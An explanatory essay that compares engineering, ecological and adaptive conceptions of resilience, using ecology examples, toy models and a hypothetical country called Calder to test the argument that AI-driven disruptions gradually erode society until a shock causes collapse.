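# Engineering, ecological and adaptive conceptions of resilience in arguments about AI eroding society

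## What resilience means and why arguments about AI depend on it

Resilience is the ability of a system to cope with disturbance. The word entered ecology in 1973, and researchers have since applied it to economies, cities, states and civilizations. The word covers several properties, and a system can have plenty of one and very little of another. *Return speed* is how fast a system returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance. *Basin size* is how large a disturbance a system can take and still return to the same way of working. *Adaptive capacity* is the ability of the people in a system to learn and to change its rules or structure so that it keeps working. Some writers add *transformative capacity*, the ability to create a different kind of system when people can no longer sustain the existing one.

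The differences matter to debates about AI because some people argue that AI will weaken a society's resilience until something fails. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives an explicit version of this argument, in which AI-driven disruptions wear down institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Proposals for making societies safer also use the term. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which is about measuring resilience to inform AI risk management, borrows a definition of societal resilience as the ability of groups or communities "to cope with external stresses and disturbances", and acknowledges that the term is controversial. "Cope" is broad enough to fit every property in the list above, which is convenient in a definition but a problem when an argument depends on the term.

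### One shock, three verdicts

The imaginary island country of Calder has two million people and a single computer system through which all its banks settle payments. One March a cyberattack shuts the system down. Wages do not arrive, shops take only cash, and the government rules by emergency decree. A few older bank clerks, who remember how to settle accounts on paper, keep the food importers paid. After nine days the system is running again, and by May retail sales are back to their February level.

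An economist with the sales figures calls Calder resilient because sales fell steeply but recovered within two months. A constitutional lawyer looks at the decree, which lapsed because parliament declined, by one vote, to extend it. The lawyer also calls Calder resilient because it is still a democracy, but is less comfortable saying so, since a slightly longer outage might have changed the vote and led to a different kind of state. An auditor who arrives a year later sees no resilience at all, because Calder has the same single system, most of the clerks have retired, and there is no written record of what they did.

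The economist, the auditor and the lawyer agree on every fact. Suppose instead that sales took two years to recover, but in the meantime the country built a second payment system and trained staff to run it by hand. The economist and the auditor would swap verdicts, and the lawyer's would not change.

### The ball and the valley

Ecologists often explain the difference with a ball in a landscape of valleys. The ball's position is the *state* of the system, which in Calder means how many payments clear, how much people buy, and who governs. The bottom of a valley is an *equilibrium*, a state the system stays in unless something disturbs it. A *disturbance* pushes the ball up the slope, and if the push is small, the ball rolls back.

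Each valley is a *basin of attraction*, the set of conditions from which the system moves towards one regime. A *regime* is a way of working that a system's own feedbacks keep in place. Democracy in Calder is a regime to the extent that elections, courts and newspapers each make it hard for a government to get rid of the others. The ridge between two valleys is a *threshold*. Once the ball crosses it, the ball rolls into the other valley without a further push.

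*Ecological Resilience* (Gunderson, 2000) uses a ball in a valley to illustrate two conceptions of resilience. One is return speed, or how quickly the ball rolls back after a push, which depends on the steepness of the sides. The other is basin size, which is the width of the valley at the top. The two can vary independently. In a narrow valley with steep sides, the ball returns quickly after any small push, but a medium push sends it out of the valley.

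The landscape can also change. A *slow variable* is a background condition, such as skill or trust, whose gradual change moves the threshold. In Calder, one slow variable is the number of clerks who can settle accounts on paper. As they retire, payments keep clearing as before; the ball stays at the bottom of its valley while the ridge moves closer. Gunderson describes something similar in the Florida Everglades, where phosphorus built up slowly in the soil of the sawgrass marshes. Cattail took over only after a further disturbance, such as a fire, a drought or a freeze.

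The picture of a ball in a valley represents people badly, because a ball cannot redesign its valley. *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience* (Ludwig, Walker and Holling, 1997) offers a better image for this purpose, an occupied raft with a weight on top. The heavier the weight, the less the occupants can move about before the raft tips, until at some point it flips whatever they do. The weight is a slow variable, and the occupants are a source of disturbance. But the occupants also have adaptive capacity, because they can agree to balance the raft or rebuild it from loosely joined sections so that one can flip without taking the rest along. Whoever draws the system's boundary decides whether the occupants belong to the system or disturb it from outside, and in a society they plainly do both.

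### How one word came to have two definitions

Holling (1973) distinguished two properties that ecologists had grouped together as stability. He kept the word *stability* for a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable in this sense if it returns faster and fluctuates less. He used *resilience* for the ability to absorb change and still persist.

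One of Holling's main examples was the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks balsam fir in the forests of eastern Canada. Six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s, and the budworm was exceedingly rare between them. An outbreak requires mature fir and a run of unusually dry years. It devastates the mature fir and leaves spruce, birch and a dense growth of young trees. Between outbreaks, fir crowds the spruce and birch, and it would eventually exclude them if the outbreaks stopped. Holling argued that these large swings make the forest unstable but also enormously resilient, because they keep all its species in it.

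In 1984 another ecologist, Stuart Pimm, defined resilience as the rate at which a system returns to equilibrium, which is close to what Holling had called stability. *Unifying the concepts of stability and resilience in ecology* (Van Meerbeek, Jucker and Svenning, 2021) traces the use of "resilience" for a return to a stable state back to 1974. Ecologists were now using the word for both of the concepts that Holling had tried to separate.

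Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, gave the two meanings of resilience separate names. *Engineering resilience* describes behavior near an equilibrium, which researchers measure by resistance to disturbance and speed of return. *Ecological resilience* is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before its structure changes. He thought the disagreement came from different assumptions about how many stable states a system has. If it has only one, or engineers can design it to have only one, then measures such as return time are the only ones available. If it has several, return time doesn't account for the possibility that the system will settle in an undesirable one.

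Holling favored the ecological conception, and his best evidence was a set of cases in which a system could have one kind of resilience without the other. On the semi-arid grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds used to graze in short, intense bursts. The bursts favored deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, while the intervals between them favored more productive grasses that do not. Ranchers replaced the herds with cattle at a steady, moderate density. This gave the productive grasses a constant advantage, and the land yielded more in the short term. But a drought that the old mixture would have survived could now turn the grassland into shrubland. In Holling's terms, ecological resilience had fallen even though engineering resilience might be high.

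The confusion persisted despite the adjectives. By 1997 the ecologists Volker Grimm and Christian Wissel had counted more than 160 definitions of stability. Van Meerbeek and colleagues mapped 2,028 articles published between 1955 and 2019 and found two literatures with very weak links between them. They also criticize Holling's side for using the valley picture for decades more to describe systems than to measure them, although they report major progress on measurement in the most recent decade.

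Meanwhile, Holling's sense of the word had spread to the study of people and nature together, and from there into policy. Brand and Jax (2007), in *Focusing the Meaning(s) of Resilience*, object that the term came to mix description with approval as it spread. An ecologist can call a polluted lake resilient without approving of its condition, but a minister who calls for a resilient society has usually already decided which of its features ought to survive.

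### Resilience of what, to what

*From Metaphor to Measurement* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001) argues that anyone assessing resilience must specify resilience *of what* and *to what*, meaning which configuration of the system is supposed to persist and against which disturbances.

Carpenter and colleagues' main example is a lake in farming country, which can be clear or turbid. Either condition can sustain itself, so "the resilience of the lake" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which condition they mean. A manager wants to strengthen the resilience of a clear lake but weaken that of a turbid one. Resilience can be undesirable in politics too, and they mention that dictatorships can be highly resilient.

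A claim about resilience also needs to specify the period and the area it covers. Iron axes probably helped early farming societies persist by letting them clear more forest and grow more food. Eventually so little forest remained that leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil, so what made these societies more resilient in one period made them less resilient in the next. A region's resilience can also depend on help from outside. It may get through a drought because the state sends supplies, but if the state does this for many regions at once, its own resilience comes into doubt.

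The claim that "AI erodes society's resilience" is incomplete unless it specifies what is supposed to be resilient, to what, over what period, who bears the burden, and what resilience means. The claim could be about competitive elections, high employment, a banking system that clears payments, or a public that can tell real reports from fabricated ones, and AI could weaken one of these while strengthening another. A cyberattack, a recession, a disputed election and a failure of the AI services themselves would each test society differently. *Resilience Definitions*, from the University of Nebraska's Center for Resilience, gives an example of preparing for the wrong disturbance: international travel in Europe had come to rely on aircraft, with less emphasis on ground and water transport, when a volcano in Iceland filled the air with ash in 2010. Resilience itself could mean return speed,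 basin size or adaptive capacity.

A completed version for Calder might be that, over the next ten years, the banks' use of AI to reconcile accounts will shorten the longest payment outage the country can go through without parliament making emergency rule permanent. This may well be false, but it is clear what would make it false, which was not clear for the original sentence.

Nobody can list in advance the shocks that AI will bring, so it may be reasonable to leave them unspecified in an argument about AI. Resilience researchers call the broad ability to cope with unspecified disturbances *general resilience*, and in a 1973 paper Holling had already recommended designing systems to absorb events "in whatever unexpected form they may take". Leaving the shocks open makes resilience harder to measure. Anyone making such an argument still has to say which regime they hope to keep, because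 many existing arrangements have both defenders and victims.

### The erosion argument in three steps

Without its details, the argument that AI erodes society looks like this:

1. AI causes disruptions in a society.
2. The disruptions lower the society's resilience.
3. A later shock does lasting damage that the society would once have absorbed.

Which meaning of resilience makes each step true?

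Almost everyone accepts that AI causes disruptions, but it matters what kind they are. A disruption can push a society away from its usual state, or it can move the threshold beyond which the society won't return. If the society recovers fully from each push before the next one arrives, the pushes don't accumulate, however many there are. The speed of recovery therefore matters a great deal when disruptions come close together. Disruptions that wear away a slow variable do accumulate, even after their visible effects have gone. Other disruptions help. Outbreaks of budworm help the forest persist, and Calder could have come out of its nine days with a second payment system. Someone who argues that AI erodes society therefore needs to explain why these particular disruptions neither renew the society nor teach it anything.

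The second step can be true in one sense and false in another at the same time. Suppose Calder's banks hand their reconciliation work to AI. Small faults that used to take a clerk an afternoon now take seconds to fix, so return speed goes up. The banks stop replacing clerks who leave, so the country can survive only a shorter failure of the automated system, and basin size goes down. Adaptive capacity could rise or fall. Engineers with good AI tools could design a backup sooner, or eventually nobody in Calder might understand the system well enough to see the need for one. An analyst who times recoveries will reject the second step, while one who counts clerks will accept it, and both will have measured correctly. The ranchers' grassland was a similar case, since yields improved while its protection against drought disappeared.

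Return speed alone cannot establish the third step. The simplest models behind it have one equilibrium, to which the system always returns. Ludwig and colleagues remark that such a system "cannot fail us or surprise us", because the model excludes collapse by assumption. A slow return can still be awful. A forty-year depression would ruin most of the lives it touched, even if it eventually ended. For damage that does not end by itself, the argument requires either a second regime beyond a threshold, which concerns basin size, or a population that has lost the ability to rebuild, which concerns adaptive capacity.

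Even if society crosses a threshold, that may not be enough to support the strongest conclusions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether anyone can reverse it. Society can recover from a long collapse, so widespread institutional damage is only "the beginning of the argument". The damage would be hard to reverse if there were *hysteresis*, meaning that undoing the cause of a regime change does not undo the change. Lakes offer some support for taking this possibility seriously. Carpenter and colleagues report that people have restored very few turbid lakes to clear water, and that the restored lakes often need continuing intervention to stay clear.

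The lake example also suggests that steps two and three may share a cause. Phosphorus in the surrounding soil shrinks the basin of the clear-water regime and makes large pulses of pollution more likely after heavy rain. AI could similarly weaken what keeps a society in its current regime and make a shock to that regime more likely. An estimate of the combined risk that treats the two steps as independent would then be too low.

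A change in the meaning of "resilience" between steps two and three is easy to miss. For example, someone might show that a society now recovers more slowly from small setbacks, which is evidence about return speed, and conclude that a large shock will tip it into a different regime, which is a claim about basin size. The inference is sometimes sound, but it needs a separate premise about how the two properties are linked in that society. Ludwig and colleagues think that lengthening return times may be a symptom of a shrinking basin, though they call the connection "not completely straightforward".

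## Resilience as the speed of return after a shock

Return speed is the easiest of the conceptions to write down. Suppose that the payment outage leaves Calder's weekly retail sales 40% below normal, and that every week afterwards closes the same fraction of whatever gap remains. The gap then shrinks exponentially:

d(t) = d(0) e^(−Lt)

Here d(0) is the displacement just after the shock, d(t) is the displacement after a time t, and L is the *return rate*. If L is 0.5 per week, sales are 24% below normal after one week, 15% after two, 5% after four and less than 1% after eight.

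The gap never quite reaches zero, so measuring the recovery time requires a convention. The usual one is the *return time*, the time a displacement takes to fall to 1/e, or about 37%, of its initial size. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) quotes this measure from Pimm. The return time equals 1/L, which is two weeks for Calder, and it would still be two weeks if the outage had cost only 10% of sales.

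People who say that an economy "recovered in two months" usually mean the time it took to get nearly back to normal. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, call this the *convergence time*. Unlike L, it depends on the size of the shock. With the same L, Calder needs 7.4 weeks to get from a 40% gap to a 1% gap, but only 4.6 weeks from a 10% gap. A country can therefore recover in less time than it did before merely because the shock was smaller.

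A real economy has several gaps to close at once. If Calder's shops also ran up debts during the outage, and those debts shrink at only 0.05 per week, then L for the two together is 0.05. The return time is then twenty weeks, and an economist who looked only at sales would miss most of the recovery.

When the variables affect each other, the analyst works out how a small displacement of each one changes the speeds of the variables near the equilibrium, and puts the results in a matrix. This step is called linearization. In the simplest case, the matrix has certain patterns of displacement that shrink without changing shape, each at its own rate. Nearly every shock contains at least a little of the slowest pattern, which eventually makes up almost all of the remaining displacement. L is the rate at which that pattern shrinks, and it equals minus the real part of the matrix's *dominant eigenvalue*,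 the one with the largest real part.

### Worse before better

L describes the end of a recovery, which can be very different from the beginning. Krakovská and colleagues illustrate this with systems that have identical return times, two of which are easy to apply to Calder. The first variable is a backlog of stuck payments, which clears at a rate of 2 per month, and the second is the shops' unpaid bills, which clear at a rate of 1 per month. The backlog also creates new unpaid bills, at a rate of 1 per month for each unit of backlog in one version of Calder and 5 in the other.

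Both versions start with a backlog of 100 million and no unpaid bills. Unpaid bills peak after three weeks in both, at 25 million with the weak link and 125 million with the strong link. By then, the backlog that caused them has fallen to 25 million. The return time is one month in both versions because the link between the variables does not affect L.

In 1997 the ecologists Michael Neubert and Hal Caswell proposed a measure of this called *reactivity*, the fastest rate at which any small shock can grow at the moment it hits. If A is the matrix from the linearization and Aᵀ is its transpose, reactivity is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. It is about 1.05 per month for the strong link and −0.79 for the weak one. A positive value means that some shocks grow before they shrink, though others may shrink from the start.

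The displacement can keep growing for some time after the shock. In a predator-prey model that Verdy and Caswell (2008) analyze in *Sensitivity analysis of reactive ecological dynamics*, the worst-case displacement peaks 5.7 time units after a shock that hits only the predators. Reactivity also seems to be common outside models. In *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability*, Yang, Coyte and colleagues (2023) found it in all six of the natural microbial communities for which they had data, although each had only four or five types of microbe. In their simulations, reactive communities recovered from a single shock but were more likely than others to lose species when shocks came often.

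Lutscher (2019) points out in *Reactivity* that a system with a single variable cannot be reactive, so an analyst who tracks one headline figure will never see the effect. Reactivity also depends on a judgment about how much each variable counts towards the total displacement, whereas L stays the same whatever units the analyst chooses. If Calder's government considers a million in unpaid bills only a tenth as bad as a million in stuck payments, even the strong version is no longer reactive.

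Quoting only the return rate, L, can make a system look more stable than other measures would. In *Resilience, reactivity and variability*, Arnoldi, Loreau and Haegeman (2015) compared L with three other measures of stability near an equilibrium, based on the initial response to a shock and on the response to continual disturbance. They proved that L is always at least as high as the other three. In some of their examples, the measures differ by orders of magnitude.

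### Resistance and the area lost

*Resistance* is how little a given shock displaces a system. Holling counted it as part of engineering resilience, but it is useful to separate it from return speed because one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a neighboring country suffers the same cyberattack as Calder and loses only 10% of its sales, but has a return time of eight weeks. That country has more resistance than Calder but a lower return speed.

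Resistance and recovery also diverge in field experiments. In a semiarid grassland that went through a three-year drought, added nitrogen lowered the resistance of total plant mass but improved its recovery (Xu, Liu and colleagues, *Nitrogen deposition and mowing differentially alter the resistance and recovery of grassland*). However, *Vegetation resistance and resilience to a decade-long dry period*, which covers grasslands in northern China, reports no such trade-off where average rainfall was below 250 millimeters a year. In wetter places, resistance kept rising with rainfall while recovery declined slightly.

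Whether resistance or recovery matters more depends on what someone wants to predict. Isbell, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting temporal stability and resilience from resistance and recovery*, used data from the world's longest-running biodiversity experiment. Resistance in a single year predicted, with moderate accuracy, how steady plant growth would be over a quarter of a century, and adding recovery improved the prediction only slightly. But they needed both to predict how close an ecosystem would be to normal after a disturbance.

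Engineers who study disasters often fold the two into one number. The earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed the standard version in 2003, in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*. They plot a system's performance over time as a percentage of normal. The curve drops when the earthquake hits and climbs as repairs proceed, and the loss of resilience is the area between the curve and the 100% line:

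loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

Q(t) is performance at time t, and the integral runs from the shock to full recovery. If an earthquake cuts a hospital's capacity to 50% and repairs restore it at a steady rate over ten weeks, the lost area is a triangle of ½ × 50 × 10 = 250 percentage-point weeks, equivalent to closing the whole hospital for two and a half weeks. Stronger walls that halved the initial drop would halve the loss, and so would a repair crew that worked twice as fast. Much of the measure's appeal is that it lets a planner compare the cost of the walls with the cost of the crew.

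For an exponential recovery, the area is d(0)/L. Calder loses 40/0.5 = 80 percentage-point weeks of sales, and its neighbor, with a quarter of the drop and four times the return time, also loses 80. The two countries still may not have fared equally well. A hospital that closes completely for one week loses the same area as one that runs at 99% for a hundred weeks, but far more patients are likely to die in the first case. And if performance never gets back to 100%, the loss keeps growing as the measurement period lengthens.

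### Measuring recovery without a catastrophe

The best argument for return speed is that small shocks happen all the time, so researchers can measure L without waiting for a disaster or causing one. If Calder's banks wanted to know whether automated reconciliation had changed how quickly they recover from ordinary faults, logs from a few months before and after its introduction would provide much of the answer. It would be much harder to find out how long an outage the country could survive, because testing that directly would require a real outage.

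Researchers can estimate the return rate without picking out individual shocks. If small random disturbances keep hitting a system with one variable, the correlation between its displacement in one week and the next is e^(−L), with L measured per week. For Calder's sales this is about 0.61, and a slower recovery would bring it closer to 1. Morr and colleagues describe correlations of this kind as a popular stand-in for the return rate, but warn of numerous theoretical and practical problems with real data. One of them is that the disturbances may themselves persist. A month of bad weather makes one week's sales resemble the next week's even if shoppers recover just as fast. Good estimates may also reveal *critical slowing down*, the lengthening of recovery times as a system nears some kinds of threshold.

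The speed of recovery also matters in itself, because people have to eat while an economy recovers. And for some systems, it is reasonable to assume a single equilibrium. Few people worry that a broken router will push a telephone network into a new stable state that resists repair.

The assumption is harder to defend for a society. L comes from a linear approximation, which is reliable only for small displacements. Suppose that Calder's shops begin to close for good once sales are more than 50% down, and that the gap d shrinks at a rate of L × d × (1 − d/50) instead of L × d. Small gaps still close at almost the same rate as before, and a 5% gap takes just over two weeks to fall to 37% of its initial size. A 40% gap takes four and a half weeks and a 49% gap takes nearly nine, but a 51% gap never closes. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from 5% gaps, however many they had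 observed. *Return times and resilience*, the appendix to the 1997 paper by Ludwig and colleagues, works through a model of this type and calls such extrapolation a common error.

Records of actual recoveries can mislead in a different way. Morr and colleagues simulated the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm, salty water northwards, while adding more and more fresh water. As the strong circulation neared collapse, the median convergence time first rose and then fell sharply. They suggest that the starting points with the slowest recoveries had stopped recovering at all, and so had dropped out of the median. The return time 1/L, by contrast, grew without limit in this model. An agency that keeps statistics only on the crises its country recovered from could likewise see its average recovery time fall because the country no longer recovered from the crises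 that used to take longest.

Background conditions also have to stay the same. Some of Calder's shoppers may find during the outage that they prefer to buy from abroad, and domestic sales would then settle at a lower level even if the economy is healthy. The analyst would have to decide whether the old level is still the right baseline. Measuring L can't settle this, because L is the rate of return to a baseline the analyst has already chosen.

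### Efficiency against persistence

Holling's objection was about management as well as measurement. He thought that managing a system for efficiency, constancy and predictability can make it less likely to persist, and that early success contributes to this. He contrasted "fail-safe" design, which is meant to prevent failure, with "safe-fail" design, which is meant to make failure survivable.

Managers in eastern Canada sprayed forests with insecticide during the 1950s and 1960s to suppress the spruce budworm. The spraying reduced tree deaths and kept the pulp and paper industry alive, and the industry then built more mills. But a moderate infestation persisted over larger and larger areas of uniform, partly protected forest. In Holling's view, this left both the forest and the economy open to a worse outbreak than any before.

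Salmon hatcheries on the west coast of North America followed a similar course. They made catches larger and more predictable, which attracted more boats and investment. The extra fishing drove many of the less productive wild stocks to local extinction, and the industry came to depend on a few hatchery-supported stocks. Those stocks then began to grow less productive as ocean conditions changed.

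These cases are good evidence that control can create dependence, but weaker evidence against fast recovery. Spraying kept the trees from losing their needles, but it did not make a stripped forest grow back sooner. The hatcheries kept catches steady. In both cases managers achieved resistance and constancy rather than speed. Someone who cites these cases to show that quick recovery is dangerous needs a further case in which the speed itself did the harm.

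The New Brunswick forests also show that damage can come from something other than the shock everyone is watching for. The major crisis there came in the late 1970s, when an inventory report found that there would not be enough wood to supply the existing mills. Past harvests and years of moderate budworm damage had used up the surplus. The province passed a law that restructured licensing and forest management, and Holling considered the result a hesitant move towards a more sustainable path.

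He also looked for counterexamples to his own view and found a good one in birds and mammals. They keep their body temperature within a narrow band, close to the level that would kill them, and use about ten times as much metabolic energy as cold-blooded animals. By his argument, this should be disastrous. They do survive a narrower range of internal temperatures, spanning about 20°C compared with 40°C for cold-blooded land animals. Yet they have flourished, and tight regulation lets them stay active in places and seasons that cold-blooded animals cannot use.

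Holling attributed the difference to the kind of regulation. Five mechanisms, from evaporative cooling to metabolic heat production, control a mammal's temperature. None is especially efficient, but they work over different and overlapping ranges, so the animal does not depend on any one of them. The forest managers had relied mainly on spraying, which became steadily more expensive as oil prices and public opposition to pesticides rose.

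## Resilience as the size of a basin of attraction

A return rate measures how fast a system recovers once recovery is under way. The system recovers only if the shock leaves it in its original basin of attraction. Shallow lakes are among the best-studied examples of systems with more than one basin.

In a clear lake, rooted plants hold the sediment in place, which keeps the water clear enough for light to reach them. In a turbid lake, algae block the light, so the plants cannot grow back, and phosphorus from the exposed sediment feeds more algae. Two lakes that receive the same runoff can therefore stay in different regimes for a long time.

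A toy model with invented numbers is enough to produce this. Let P be the concentration of phosphorus in the water, in micrograms per liter:

dP/dt = I − 0.5P + R

I is the yearly inflow from farms, 0.5P is the amount that washes out or settles, and R is the release from the sediment. R is zero while P is below 40. Above 40 the algae shade out the plants, and R jumps to 10.

With an inflow of 15, a clear lake settles at a concentration of 30. If farmers use more fertilizer and the inflow rises to 19, the concentration rises to 38 and the water stays clear. At an inflow of 21, the concentration passes 40, the sediment starts releasing its phosphorus, and the lake settles at 62. If the farmers then cut the inflow back to 15, the lake settles at 50 instead of 30, because the sediment is still adding 10 to the inflow. The lake turns turbid when the inflow rises above 20 but clears only when it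 drops below 10. Between those values, its condition depends on its history, which is called hysteresis.

Hysteresis makes a change harder to reverse, but not necessarily irreversible. These farmers can get their clear lake back if they cut the inflow much further than they would have needed to prevent the change. But if the sediment released 25 instead of 10, the lake would stay turbid even with no inflow, at least until the sediment had no more to release. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes regime shifts as "difficult or effectively impossible to reverse" on the timescales that matter to managers. The existence of a threshold does not determine how difficult it is to reverse the shift in a particular system, or whether it can be reversed at all.

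A storm can do the same damage as the farmers. With an inflow of 15, the lake recovers from a storm that raises the concentration by 8, to 38, but a storm that adds 12 turns it turbid. With an inflow of 19, a storm that adds 3 is enough to turn it turbid. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, explain that a system can change regime either by crossing a threshold or because the threshold moves past the system's current state.

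The remedies differ in the same way. Managers can treat a turbid lake with chemicals that lock up the phosphate, which pushes the ball back over the ridge. Farmers can also reduce the phosphorus in their soils, which widens the valley that represents clear water. The chemicals may well work sooner, but they leave the lake as exposed to the next storm as it was to the last one.

### Measuring a basin

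Walker and colleagues break basin size into several quantities. *Latitude* is the width of the basin, and *precariousness* is how close the system is to the threshold. They also include *resistance*, which is how hard the system is to move, because a shock pushes a more resistant system less far towards any threshold.

In the toy lake, the clear basin runs from 0 to 40. A wet spring might leave the concentration at 37 instead of 30, which makes the lake more precarious without changing its latitude. A deeper lake would have more resistance because the same runoff would mix into more water. The distinction between latitude and precariousness matters because real systems seldom sit at the bottom of the basin. Disturbances and people's decisions keep moving them within it, so the size of shock they can take varies from month to month.

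A system can be close to a threshold without being likely to cross it. Walker and colleagues argue that birds and mammals can live near their lethal temperature because a hundred million years of natural selection gave them strong resistance. Fisheries and farms under modern management have no such history, so they are much more likely to cross a threshold. The same argument applies to institutions. A court system that has operated near some limit for two centuries probably has defenses that nobody has written down. One redesigned last year may have them too, but we can't infer that from its age.

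Distance to the threshold is a single number only when the system has a single variable. Calder might survive a steep fall in sales, or the loss of most of its older clerks, but not moderate losses of both. One cautious measure is the smallest disturbance, in any direction, that would tip the system. But if a basin is wide almost everywhere and narrow in one place, this measure reflects only the narrow place.

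Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed measuring the volume of the basin instead. *Basin stability* is the share of random disturbances from which a system returns. To estimate it, the analyst picks a range of disturbed states, simulates the system from random starting points within that range, and counts how many runs return. If S is the true share and T is the number of simulations, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/T). With 500 simulations, it is below 0.023, however many variables the system has.

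Menck and colleagues used the method on a puzzle about networks. The parts of a power grid have to run at the same frequency, and the usual analysis, based on linearization, implies that a network with random connections is best at keeping its parts in step. Real grids are much more regular than that. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 oscillators, first connecting each one to its neighbors on a ring and then rewiring the connections until they were random. As the networks became more random, the linear measure of stability improved but basin stability fell exponentially. The grids of the western United States and the United Kingdom lie between the regular and random extremes, as do the brain networks of cats and macaques. Menck and colleagues conjecture that such networks are a compromise between the two kinds of stability, but they did not show that engineers or evolution had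 arrived at it for this reason.

Measuring the size of a basin of attraction requires a model of the system that holds far from equilibrium. Such models exist for oscillators but not for parliaments. The measurement also requires choosing which disturbances to count, and that choice can determine the result.

### Two land registries

Suppose Calder keeps a register of who owns its land. Buyers record their purchases because the register is reliable, and the register is reliable because buyers record their purchases. If enough of the entries are wrong, people stop bothering and settle ownership in other ways, which makes the register worse. A simple model of an institution like this is

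dx/dt = r x (1 − x)(x − a)

where x is how well the institution functions. It is healthy at 1 and has failed at 0. The threshold is a, and r sets the pace of change.

The institution stays where it is if x equals 0, a or 1, because one of the factors is then zero. Between a and 1 all the factors are positive, so x climbs back towards 1. Below a the factor (x − a) is negative, so x falls to 0. Close to 1, x is about 1 and (x − a) is about 1 − a, so the remaining gap shrinks at a rate of r(1 − a), which is the return rate. The width of the basin, measured from the healthy state down to the threshold, is 1 − a.

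A registry that clerks keep on paper might have r = 1 per year and a = 0.2, which gives it a return rate of 0.8 per year and a basin width of 0.8. An automated registry might have r = 4 per year and a = 0.7, for example because its software quickly fills gaps by inference from neighboring entries but needs most of those entries to be right. Its return rate is then 1.2 per year and its basin width is 0.3.

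A shock of 0.4 leaves either registry at 0.6. The paper registry recovers. The automated one is below its threshold and fails completely. For smaller shocks, the ranking is different:

| Size of shock | Paper registry: years to get within 0.01 of full health | Automated registry: years to get within 0.01 of full health |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.20 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
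| 0.29 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.40 | 6.4 | never |

The automated registry recovers faster from every shock up to 0.25, which is five-sixths of the largest shock it can survive. An auditor with fifty years of records might find that it had recovered faster every time. The records would show signs of trouble only if a shock had pushed the registry into the narrow band just short of the threshold, where it is already very close to failing.

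The basin stability of the two registries depends on which shocks the analyst counts. If shocks of every size from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the paper registry returns from 80% of them and the automated one from 30%. If shocks never exceed 0.5, the figures are 100% and 60%. If they never exceed 0.25, both figures are 100%, and the auditor is right to prefer the automated registry for its speed.

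Calder might also be unable to wait long for its registry to recover. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* presents a version of basin stability that can take return time into account, and a deadline changes the comparison between the registries. If recovery has to take less than three years, the automated registry can handle shocks of up to 0.15 and the paper one only 0.09. With five years, they are almost equal, at about 0.26. The paper registry's wider basin is an advantage only if Calder can tolerate a bad register for more than five years.

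The numbers are invented, so none of this is evidence that automation shrinks basins. But showing that a real institution has a wide basin will require evidence other than fast recovery.

### When slow recovery warns of a threshold

The two measures sometimes move together. If r stays at 1 and the paper registry's threshold rises gradually from 0.2 to 0.7, its return rate and the width of its basin both fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Anyone timing its recoveries would have good reason to worry. The comparison with the automated registry is misleading because r differs as well. A registry that changed gradually from paper to software would end up recovering faster than it did at the start, even though its basin had shrunk to less than half its original width.

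The link is tightest in the equation

dx/dt = m − x²

where m is a slow variable. If m is positive, there is a stable equilibrium at x = √m and a threshold at x = −√m. The distance between them is 2√m. Near the equilibrium, a small displacement shrinks at a rate of 2√m as well. As m falls, the equilibrium and the threshold approach each other, and at m = 0 they meet and vanish, leaving the system nowhere nearby to settle. Mathematicians call this a *fold bifurcation*.

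The two quantities are equal only because of the choice of units. However, both shrink in proportion to √m near any typical fold, because the equations of a smoothly changing system look approximately like this one there. Recovery therefore slows down as such a threshold approaches, whether the system is a lake or a market, and an observer can detect the slowdown without knowing the system's equations. This is why critical slowing down has attracted so much interest.

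If m falls from 1 to 0.01, the return rate falls from 2 to 0.2. The correlation between displacements one time unit apart rises from 0.14 to 0.82, and if random disturbances stay the same, the variance grows roughly tenfold. Researchers call rising correlation and variance *early warning signals*, but they come rather late, since m has already moved three-quarters of the way to the fold by the time the return rate has halved.

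Jarvis, McCann and colleagues (2016) provide some support from biology in *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*. They built a population model from growth rates measured in experiments, and the model slowed down near a critical temperature that they had also tested experimentally.

### Tests on past societies

Archaeologists can look for the same signals in societies whose fate they already know. In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) used radiocarbon dates to estimate the size of farming populations from 8,000 to 4,000 years ago. Each date covers a range of possible years, and adding up the ranges for a region's finds gives a curve that should rise when more people were leaving things behind. Earlier work with more than 13,500 dates had found booms and busts in 10 of 12 regions,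 with declines of 30 to 60 percent, according to EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*.

In seven of nine regional datasets, both correlation and variance rose before collapse. Downey and colleagues used simulations to check whether biased sampling, the decay of older remains or errors in calibrating the dates could have produced the pattern, and concluded that this was unlikely. The signals would have been hard to use as forecasts. IFLScience's *warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations* reports that they appeared around present-day Paris 6,800 and 6,300 years ago and that the population crashed 6,225 years ago, so the first signal came more than five centuries before the crash.

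Tree rings allow much finer dating. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) counted the trees that people in the American Southwest felled for building each year between about 500 and 1300. Building came in bursts that match periods archaeologists had already identified from pottery and architecture. At the end of each burst, communities broke up and people adopted new styles and settlement patterns. Scheffer and colleagues removed the long-term trend from the counts, then measured correlation and variance in a moving window, usually 60 years long, within each period.

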